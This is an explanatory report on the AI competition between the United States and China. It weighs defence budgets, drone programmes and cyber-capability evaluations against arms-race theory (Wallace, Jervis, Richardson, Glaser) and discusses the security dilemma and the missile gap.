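# The AI arms race between great powers and the fragmentation of the global internet

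## The powers, the technology and the network

"AI arms race" is the common name for the competition among great powers, above all the United States and China, to build and use artificial intelligence (AI) for military and economic advantage. A great power here means a state whose military and economic strength affects security worldwide. While this competition has intensified, many governments have also moved to bring data, networks, chips and AI models under national control. The two developments affect each other because AI services run on the same cables, data centres and platforms as the rest of the internet.

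### Why states want AI

Economists call a technology general-purpose when the whole economy uses it, as with electricity. AI looks general-purpose too, and governments worry about falling behind because a state with poor AI could end up with weaker factories, laboratories and armed forces.

The economic case rests partly on forecasts. *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (Späth, 2026), cites a projection that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. The projection is a rough guide at best, because it dates from 2023, before most of today's systems existed. Factories provide more concrete evidence. The Chinese carmaker BYD runs its Xi'an plant with about 97 per cent autonomy, and an analysis of its manufacturing concluded that BYD builds a rival to Tesla's Model 3 for 15 per cent less than Tesla spends in Shanghai.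 Not all of that saving comes from AI, since BYD also makes many of its own parts, but the case illustrates Späth's wider argument that population should matter less, and computing power more, as machines take over work. For most of modern history, the supply of workers limited what a state could produce.

Armed forces already use AI to analyze intelligence and help choose targets. Software searches satellite images, drone video and soldiers' social media posts for enemy positions in minutes, a job that would take human analysts days. Before the first American strikes on Iran in February 2026, planners used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System to select more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Maven combined software from the data company Palantir with Claude, a model from the American AI company Anthropic. In earlier tests, a Maven team of 20 people matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person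 team that picked targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Späth, Israel's army went from about 50 targets a year in Gaza to about 100 a day. These figures measure speed, not how often the targets were correct.

Militaries also put AI in weapons. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio, so jamming the radio defeats the drone. Some Ukrainian drones now carry a camera and a small computer that can lock on to a target and finish the attack without a radio link. Ukraine insists that a human confirms each strike. Späth doubts that the rule will last, since confirmation takes time and heavy jamming makes it impossible.

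In cyber operations, the attacker looks for a flaw in a program and writes code, called an exploit, to take advantage of it. AI models have become good at both. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test AI models, had several models attack a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real break-in would be harder, but real break-ins have begun. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an attacker's breach of several large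 South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Civilian and military users share much of this technology. Claude, which was used to help plan the strikes on Iran, is also a commercial product that companies use to write software. A government can therefore come to see a commercial lead as a matter of defence. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models.

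### The AI stack

An AI service depends on a series of layers that practitioners call the AI stack. From the bottom up:

- Minerals and machines. Chips need refined minerals, including rare earth elements, a group of metals of which China refines about 90 per cent. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the Dutch company ASML makes nearly all the advanced ones.
- Chips. AI runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out a great many simple calculations at the same time. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design them and pay others to make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan.
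- Data centres and energy. A data centre houses thousands of chips together with their cooling and power supply. The chips provide compute, the processing power that developers need to train a model and then again each time somebody uses it.
- Cloud. Cloud companies rent out compute over the internet, so a developer in one country can train a model on chips in another.
- Models. A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the system gives useful answers. Training takes data and rare skills: by some estimates fewer than 1,000 people can build a frontier model, meaning one at the current limit of capability. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model.
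- Applications. These are the products that people use, from chatbots and coding tools to Maven.

Whoever controls a layer can withhold it from everyone who builds on it. A layer that very few parties control is a chokepoint, and ASML's machines are a clear example. Späth concludes that no state apart from the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer, however much it spends. Even those two depend on other countries, since American industry relies on minerals that China refines, and China wants Dutch machines that contain American parts.

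How much of the stack a state needs depends on what it wants to do. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, but a country with one modest data centre can run a finished open-weight model for a tax office or a border agency. Companies can also use open-weight models instead of training their own, and their customers may not know. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to trace because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

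### How the internet holds together

The internet has no owner. It consists of tens of thousands of independent networks, run by telephone companies, universities, governments and businesses, that exchange data by the same rules. These shared rules allow a student in Nairobi to open the website of a library in Oslo.

The student's computer has the library's name from the web address, but it needs the numerical address that every machine offering a service on the internet has. The domain name system (DNS) turns names into these addresses. For a name ending in ".no", a server near the student queries one of the internet's root servers for the location of the ".no" directory. That directory, which a Norwegian organisation runs, points to the library's own name server, which supplies the address. Servers store recent answers, so most lookups skip some of these steps. The system gives the same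 answer in Nairobi as in Tokyo because everybody uses the same root, the master list of endings such as ".no" and ".com". ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates that list. It also distributes blocks of addresses through five regional registries, so that no two networks claim the same ones.

The computer then cuts the request into small packets and labels each with the Oslo address. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. Every network uses these announcements to choose where to send a packet next, so no single machine has the whole route. The announcements follow a shared standard, the Border Gateway Protocol, which relies largely on trust. In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered operators to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses.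 The announcement was meant for Pakistan alone, but it leaked to a larger carrier abroad and spread from there, and much of the world lost YouTube for about two hours. Operators have since added checks that catch many, but not all, false routes.

The packets travel between Africa and Europe through fibre-optic cables on the seabed. Such cables carry nearly all data between continents, and satellites carry the rest. Groups of telephone companies used to pay for most of the cables, but Google, Meta and other technology companies now pay for many. Wherever a cable comes ashore, its landing station is on a state's territory.

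By "the internet", most people mean the search engines, app stores, social networks and cloud services that run on these shared addresses, routes and names. The owners of these platforms decide who may join, and the states where they operate can order them to remove material or to leave. A country can therefore stay connected to the common system while its people use quite different services from people elsewhere. China's government, for example, blocks Google and Facebook, and Chinese platforms have taken their place.

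### Who competes, and how things stand

The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI. Segal calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work linked AI chips can do, and China had about 15 per cent. Both countries have built a great deal in the year and a half since. Späth cites a forecast that Chinese data-centre capacity will nearly triple between 2025 and 2030, but expects American companies to build so much that the balance will hardly change. China is stronger in research talent, training close to half of the world's top AI researchers, though the United States is better at attracting them.

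This report counts Russia as a great power because of its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, rather than its AI industry. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but in mid-2026 Späth found only one leading model from outside the United States and China, made by the French company Mistral. Russia's military power still gives it a place in great-power diplomacy. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) reported plans for a rare meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents that November.

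The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea form a middle group that hopes to gain an advantage in some layer of the AI stack and so depend less on Washington and Beijing. Segal doubts they will succeed, because the gap between them and the two leaders will widen if models keep needing huge amounts of energy and capital, and will widen further if AI speeds up its own development. Taiwan and the Netherlands matter because each is home to one company that nobody can yet replace.

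Private companies do most AI development. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The American companies at the frontier are mainly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts them with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers, any of which may produce the next surprise.

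In late 2026 American companies make the most capable models, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones, which are some months behind. The size of the gap depends on the model and the test. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It put Chinese models seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI (2026), the American testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June, and about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. In April CAISI had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

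The gap seems to be closing fastest in cyber operations. UK AISI (2026) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, against six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee says that a safe six-month lead no longer exists. It relies on an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model in September could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model from five months earlier. The committee is arguing for action against Chinese models and has reason to stress the worst case, but the British results also suggest that the gap is narrowing. However, American companies may have a lead that comparisons of public models miss. Mythos Preview's developer, for example, judged it too dangerous for general release.

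The main events so far:

- July 2017: China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- October 2022: The United States imposes export controls, legal limits on sales abroad, on advanced AI chips for China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT and brings AI chatbots to a mass public.
- January 2025: A cheap, capable model from DeepSeek sets off a $1 trillion fall in US technology shares.
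- February 2026: The United States opens its war on Iran with strikes that AI helped to plan.
- June 2026: Washington suspends Anthropic models under export controls, as SecureWorld's *Alert* recounts.
- September 2026: The two presidents agree on a channel for AI risks, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- November 2026: They meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, as reported by Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

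Can the competition become an arms race, in which rivals build up their arms abnormally fast because of one another? Can it also divide the internet into parts that no longer fully exchange data, services or content?

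## What counts as an arms race, and whether this is one

Scholars of international security use the term "arms race" more narrowly than politicians and journalists, who apply it to almost any military competition. By the scholars' usual definition, the United States and China were not in an AI arms race in late 2026, although the American government had requested a defence budget large enough to raise the question.

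### Wallace's definition

The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a definition that can be tested against budget figures. It comes from a 1979 article, "Arms Races and Escalation", which the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies to AI. The definition has four conditions:

- Abnormal growth on both sides at once. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, sometimes by 20 to 25, in two or more states at the same time.
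- Rivalry as the cause. The growth comes from the military competition itself and not from unrelated domestic forces. A government that orders warships to save jobs in its shipyards does not meet this condition.
- Interdependence. Each state's foreign and defence policy depends heavily on the other's.
- Comparable strength. The states have roughly similar capabilities.

A budget that grows by 4.5 per cent a year doubles in about 16 years, compared with about seven years at 10 per cent and about three at 25 per cent.

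Other scholars use a different threshold or give no number, and some consider the size of armed forces as well as spending. Most still require growth well above the normal rate. The standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In such races, both sides spend a growing share of their wealth and often gain little or no advantage over each other.

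### Modernisation, technology races and commercial races

Armed forces modernise all the time by replacing old equipment with new. Scharre points out that under Wallace's definition, even modernisation aimed at a particular rival is not an arms race unless spending also grows abnormally fast. For example, an air force that retires some jets and buys drones with the savings is modernising.

In a technology race, states compete to develop or adopt a technology first, whether or not it is a weapon. Scharre's example is industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7 per cent in Russia, which did not. The industrial countries turned their wealth into military power, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. A technology race can therefore matter more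 than an arms race, even if no state's defence budget grows unusually fast. Scharre similarly expects the larger long-term advantages of AI to come from its civilian uses.

AI companies are in a commercial race for customers and investors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry. Their race contributes to the military competition because armed forces buy their products, but most of the money involved does not pay for weapons.

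### Scharre's argument in 2021

Scharre argued that there was no AI arms race. One reason was that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, so a country that adopts it is not necessarily arming. His main reason was that military AI budgets were far too small, though he accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on comparable strength and interdependence. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had identified $5 billion of AI-related research and development in American defence spending for fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

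This argument is incomplete because Wallace's threshold concerns growth, while 0.7 per cent is a share, and a small programme can grow very fast. But with so small a share, AI could have had little effect on the total. To raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 per cent, AI spending would have had to go from $5 billion to $40 billion in a single year.

"AI arms race" would be accurate in Wallace's sense only if both countries' military spending were growing abnormally fast and AI accounted for much of the growth. If the growth came from missiles and ships, it would be an arms race, but not an AI arms race.

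### The American budget for 2027

The Trump administration asked for $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Published figures put the increase at 42 to 44 per cent. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) gives the higher figure. Both are far above Wallace's threshold, even after adjusting for inflation.

However, the administration sought only $1.15 trillion of the request through the ordinary annual budget. It sought the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by a simple majority. The ordinary part alone would be roughly 10 per cent more than the previous year's total, an increase that would fall below the threshold after inflation. Whether American spending grows abnormally in 2027 therefore depends almost entirely on the reconciliation bill.

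The same is true of the most dramatic number in the request. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

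This looks like an explosion in spending on autonomous weapons, but the comparison is misleading. The $225.9 million is what one office received, not what the whole Pentagon spent on drones and autonomy. DAWG has since absorbed Replicator, a programme from the Biden years to buy thousands of cheap drones, and the new request gathers many kinds of spending under the office's name. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of it:

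| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Collaborative autonomy, in which machines work together with little human direction, is the item closest to AI and makes up about 8 per cent of the money. Some of the drones will also carry AI, but the table does not show how many.

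Nearly all of the money was also uncertain, because the ordinary budget request contained only $1 billion for DAWG and the other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation. Pentagon officials described the reconciliation money as a one-time increase, so even full approval might have produced a single jump rather than years of rapid growth. In October 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. This is probably largely the same money as the $53.6 billion, since Pentagon officials had placed the DAWG request in the reconciliation bill in April, although Oliverio treats the two as separate.

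Congress has not passed that bill. In July House Republicans proposed a version with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion. The House adopted the budget resolution behind it by two votes, and the Senate did not vote before the November midterms. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January, after which Republicans can no longer use the procedure. On 12 November President Trump urged Senate Republicans to act immediately, but several of them opposed the bill. Six days later their leader, John Thune, was still unsure it had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

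The ordinary budget is also unfinished. House appropriators released a $1 trillion defence bill in June (Insinna 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The Senate committee's bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion and moves nearly $69 billion that the administration wanted as one-time money into the regular budget (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expects a final total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). If that total covers the same items as the President's request, American defence spending will hardly grow in 2027.

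The Senate committee's bill includes an extra $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the armed services. That is 13 times what the office received in 2026, so spending on autonomy would still grow very quickly. The $3 billion is also less than 0.3 per cent of the bill. This figure leaves out the Pentagon's other AI programmes, but Scharre's point about scale still applies to DAWG, which has attracted the most attention.

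### China's budget

In March 2026 China's government announced a defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.7 billion). This was an increase of 7 per cent before adjusting for inflation, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (2015, updated in 2026) by ChinaPower, a project of a Washington think tank. That growth is somewhat above Wallace's normal rate and clearly below the rate of an arms race. Annual increases in recent years have also usually been in the upper single digits.

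In dollars, at the exchange rates on the two announcement days, the same Chinese budgets rose 13 per cent, from $244.8 billion to $276.7 billion, which would be over the threshold. Nearly half of that increase comes from the stronger yuan.

China almost certainly spends more than it announces. For 2025 the official budget was about $246.5 billion, while two research institutes, SIPRI in Stockholm and IISS in London, estimated actual spending at $335.5 billion and $341 billion. The US Defense Department's estimate was 32 to 63 per cent above the official figure. But this gap does not mean that actual spending is growing faster than the official budget. In 2002 the Department thought actual spending might be four times the official budget. If both of its estimates are about right, the official figures have become more complete, and actual spending has grown more slowly than the official budget.

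Much less is known about China's spending on military AI. The government publishes little about how it divides its defence budget, so it is hard to produce an estimate like Bloomberg Government's for the United States. Military AI spending could be growing very fast within a total that grows by 7 per cent, but the public budget isn't detailed enough to show whether it is.

### The other conditions

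The United States and China still meet the interdependence condition. Replicator's drones were meant particularly for the Pacific, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the adversaries it cites to justify the spending.

Whether the United States and China are comparable depends on the measure. American defence spending is about three times outside estimates of China's, and the United States has about five times as much AI computing power. The two may spend about the same on military equipment. One estimate, by the defence consultancy Long Term Strategy Group, is that China spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Still, no other country comes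 as close to the United States in both AI and military spending, and Wallace requires only rough similarity.

The condition on cause is harder to judge. The Senate committee cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also the thin munitions stocks that American operations in 2026 exposed. According to Mesa, the administration's request included $47 billion to expand munitions production. Rogers was willing to consider a smaller reconciliation bill to fill "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created". Wallace's wording does not exclude spending caused by a war with Iran, since the war is not a domestic force, but replacing missiles fired at Iran is not a response to China. Other parts of the request fit the rivalry better, such as the more than $48 billion for critical minerals, for which American industry depends on Chinese refineries.

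China's budget has grown steadily, with little sign of a reaction to American budgets. It may be too early to see one, because China announced its 2026 budget in March and the Pentagon did not explain its drone plan until April. The next Chinese budget, expected in March 2027, will be a better test.

The rivalry between the United States and China therefore meets the conditions on interdependence and comparable strength, at least roughly, and partly meets the condition on cause. It does not meet the condition on growth, because China's announced growth is below the threshold and Congress has not approved the money that would put American growth above it. The Senate committee calls its bill the largest annual defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation, but also puts it at 3.22 per cent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

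### Whether money is the right measure

Wallace's test may suit battleships better than software. Each new battleship costs roughly as much as the last, whereas a trained model costs almost nothing to copy. Private investors also pay for most of the training, so the Pentagon did not have to finance Claude's development to use it in Maven. Späth estimates that at its peak Maven consumed about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day, about as much as 80,000 heavy civilian users. A large company could use that much. AI can even lower military spending when a small team does the work of a much larger one, as in the Maven tests.

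A military budget can also stay level while the weapons it buys change rapidly. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that if the reconciliation bill failed, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones and autonomous systems. Total spending would then stay flat while the number of drones rose sharply. Hegseth speaks of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years. A scholar who counted weapons instead of dollars might well call that abnormal growth.

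This objection is a good reason not to treat a small AI budget as reassuring, but it does not show that there is an arms race. Counting weapons would also require numbers for China and information on which drones have any AI. Adding private investment makes the sums much larger, but as Scharre noted, it also weakens the case for the word "arms", because most of that investment is not in weapons. Growth in data centres and commercial models is evidence of a technology race.

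Scharre suggests that armed forces could enter an "arms race in speed", each handing more decisions to machines because the other has done so. Biologists use the term "arms race" in a similar way, for predators and prey that keep adapting to each other, so that both become faster and neither gains an advantage. Such a race between armed forces would not require unusual military spending. Scharre does not count it as an arms race in the traditional sense, and treats it as a case of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe. To detect it, analysts would have to track how quickly each side automates in response to the other, and defence budgets contain little information about that.

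### One race or two

Späth argues that there are two AI contests, though talk of a global arms race implies that every country is in the same one. The United States and China compete for the best models, the most compute and the most talented researchers. Späth calls their contest "first-past-the-post", meaning that whoever leads gains a decisive advantage in the struggle for global dominance. Other states do not need to enter that contest. They can get AI that is good enough for most purposes without building frontier models, because open-weight models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. Their task is to choose which foreign suppliers to depend on, and on what terms, since almost none of them can achieve full AI sovereignty, or control over every layer of the stack.

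Ukraine is outside the leading pair and has no frontier model, but it has armed itself with AI very quickly. More than 200 Ukrainian companies help to produce AI-powered drones. Späth's division is therefore about who can build the most advanced models, and does not imply that only two countries will field dangerous AI weapons.

The division fits Wallace's condition that the rivals be comparable in strength, which few pairs of states other than the United States and China could meet in AI. Russia is comparable to the United States in nuclear weapons but not in AI. However, a finishing post belongs to a technology race, not to Wallace's arms race, in which the rivals can keep building for decades without reaching an end.

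Späth's view that first place is decisive for the two leaders is also hard to reconcile with followers catching up within months. Späth answers that the catching up may not last, because the leading companies are trying to stop others from copying their models cheaply. Washington and Beijing do not know whether a lead of several months will fade or grow, and each has to plan for the possibility that the other will keep the lead.

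## How one side's security becomes the other's threat

A government that doesn't know how far ahead its rival is, or what the rival wants, usually arms to be safe. The rival has the same doubts and arms in response. This security dilemma can cause an arms race even if neither state wants to attack.

### Jervis's account

The standard account of this problem is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). It starts from the lack of a world government to make states keep their promises, which means that even a friendly neighbour may turn hostile under new leaders. A person can bar the windows against burglars without alarming the people next door, but states have few such options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its trade, but any navy that strong could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies.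 When Germany built a fleet, British ministers objected that it could only be a weapon against Britain. They were right about its purpose, but they often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if Russia alone did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a lot of money. The memo still favoured building, because that was better than letting Russia build alone. It did not mention the option of neither side building.

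The dilemma is worse for some states than for others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could wait to see whether a foreign upheaval became a threat, but Austria had strong neighbours on several sides, so waiting was too dangerous.

Jervis argues that two conditions largely determine how severe the dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The balance depends partly on cost. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the arming soon levels off. The balance also depends on how much a side gains by striking first. If the gain is large, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side planned.

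The other condition is whether a state can tell a rival's defensive arms from its offensive ones. In the 1970s, land-based nuclear missiles could retaliate against cities or destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so each side had to worry about how many the other had. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not be used against other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without forcing the other to respond.

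Together, the two conditions give four cases:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Arms look alike | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Peaceful states can often all be safe at once. |
| Arms can be told apart | Peaceful states can choose defensive arms. Aggression is possible, but offensive arms give warning. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

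Europe before 1914 resembled the most dangerous case, although its leaders were wrong to expect a short war that the attacker would win. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis believed that most periods of history come closest to the case in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive arms look alike.

Some scholars doubt that offensive advantage is always bad. Trager (2024) uses a formal model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* to argue that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. The left-hand column therefore describes a tendency that may have exceptions.

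### Where AI fits

One can make a case for placing AI in each of the four cells.

The argument for placing AI in the most dangerous cell is that its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart and that it may give attackers the advantage. A model that finds flaws in a bank's network can help the bank repair them or help a thief break in. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show how much a drone's software lets it do on its own. An army that can choose 1,000 targets in a day gains most by striking before the enemy has moved them. The "arms race in speed" that Scharre describes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* also supports this argument. Robert Work, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals let machines decide, and the machines decided faster but worse.

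There is also evidence for the milder case, in which offensive and defensive arms look alike but defence has the advantage. In Ukraine, cheap drones find and hit advancing vehicles, so both armies struggle to take ground. In cyber operations, defenders own the code and can search it for flaws before an attacker does. If such advantages last, a state could fall somewhat behind in AI without being in danger.

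Other AI systems are easier to classify. The automated weapons that shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at ships and bases threaten nobody far away, whereas a long-range drone that explodes on its target is plainly for attack. If these systems were typical, AI would belong in the bottom row, and the column would depend on cost. If a swarm of cheap drones could exhaust a base's expensive interceptors, offence would have the advantage, though the victim might at least see the swarm coming. If interceptors were cheap, both sides could protect themselves without alarming each other. Even a defensive system can look threatening if it lets its owner attack without fear of retaliation. For this reason, some arms controllers in the 1970s opposed missile defences for cities.

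The top row fits AI better as a whole. Models and chips have both civilian and military uses, and an army can quickly put the same model to a new use. It is harder to say which column fits, and the answer may differ between cyber operations and land warfare. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expect smaller wars to speed up military AI competition by showing which systems work. They add that the effect on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether new technology favours offence or defence. As in 1914, leaders' beliefs about the balance could matter more than the balance itself.

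### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, described an arms race with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms are as follows:

- x and y are the two states' levels of arms, usually measured by spending. The terms dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.
- k is how strongly the first state reacts to the second state's arms, and l is how strongly the second reacts to the first's. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes these two constants as mutual fear.
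- a and b are the brakes. Richardson called them "fatigue and expense": the more arms a state has, the more they cost to keep and the stronger the pressure to cut them.
- g and h are grievances, which push a state to arm whatever the other side has. They are negative if the state is content.

Suppose a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.4 and g = h = 1. The two states are identical, so if they start equal they stay equal, and x can replace y. The first equation becomes dx/dt = 0.4x − 0.5x + 1, or 1 − 0.1x, which is zero when x is 10. Both sides arm when x is below 10 and cut back when it is above 10, so both settle at 10.

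Now let both sides be more fearful, with k = l = 0.6. The equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x + 1, which is positive at any level of arms. Arms grow without limit, and faster as they accumulate. If both states start with no arms and t is in years, each side's level is:

| Years | k = l = 0.4 | k = l = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

When the two states have different coefficients, arms levels settle if ab, the product of their brakes, is greater than kl, the product of their fears. In the example, ab is 0.25, while kl is 0.16 in the calm case and 0.36 in the fearful one, so arms levels settle only in the calm case.

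Fear alone can also produce a race. If k and l stay at 0.6 but both states are content, with g = h = −1, then dx/dt = 0.1x − 1. The states disarm if both start with fewer than 10 units of arms, but they race if both start with more than 10, even though neither has a grievance. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent is defensiveness.

Richardson tested the equations on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce the figures, in which the four countries' combined spending rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913 and the yearly increase grew from £5.6 million to £50.3 million. If the two alliances are alike, the equations predict a straight line when the yearly increase is plotted against total spending, and the plot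 was very nearly straight. But it has only four points, all from one arms race.

In the model, states react to each other's arms but never plan ahead, bargain or sign a treaty, and they always know exactly what the other side has. Its constants stay the same even when a new government takes office. Arms can't grow forever, but the model doesn't predict whether a race will end in war, in bankruptcy or, like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, without direct fighting. It is also unclear what x should measure for AI, since military spending excludes most of the money spent on the AI models armies use.

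### When arming makes sense

The political scientist Charles Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that an arms race is not necessarily a mistake. A state should ask whether a build-up is the best way to protect itself, given how its rival is likely to respond. A country next to a state bent on conquest may be right to arm even if its neighbour arms in return and war becomes more likely, because staying weak would be worse. Glaser calls a build-up "suboptimal" only when it does not suit the state's situation, and so reduces the state's own security and makes war needlessly likely.

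Glaser also questions Jervis's starting point. As Scharre summarises the argument, making a rival less secure isn't bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response. If it matches the build-up, both sides may end up poorer and no safer, or they may introduce a weapon that makes war worse for everyone. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from a weapon that gave neither side much of an advantage.

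In a later book, *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), Glaser identifies situations in which building up arms may be the best choice even for a state that only wants security. One arises when a new technology makes obsolete the weapons in which the state had a lead. The United States could argue that AI puts it in this position, because cheap autonomous drones may reduce the value of its large ships and aircraft.

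This reasoning requires a government to judge what its rival wants. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) contrasts greedy states, which want more than security, with insecure ones. Military strength is the usual way to deter a greedy state, but it could make an insecure state more afraid and therefore more dangerous. American and Chinese leaders must judge each other's motives with poor information, and a state can be both greedy and insecure.

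### The missile gap

Governments have misjudged their rivals' weapons as well as their intentions. In the late 1950s leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. They feared that Moscow could use this "missile gap" for blackmail or a surprise attack, and they pressed for a crash programme. According to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, later revealed that a 1961 American intelligence estimate had found only four such Soviet missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

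The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined their objections. The crash programme hastened a situation that still exists, in which a president must choose a response within minutes if warning systems report incoming missiles.

A fear can be reasonable even when it is mistaken. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb thought Germany was building one, although Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the scientists were right to act on what they knew, and the remedy was better intelligence.

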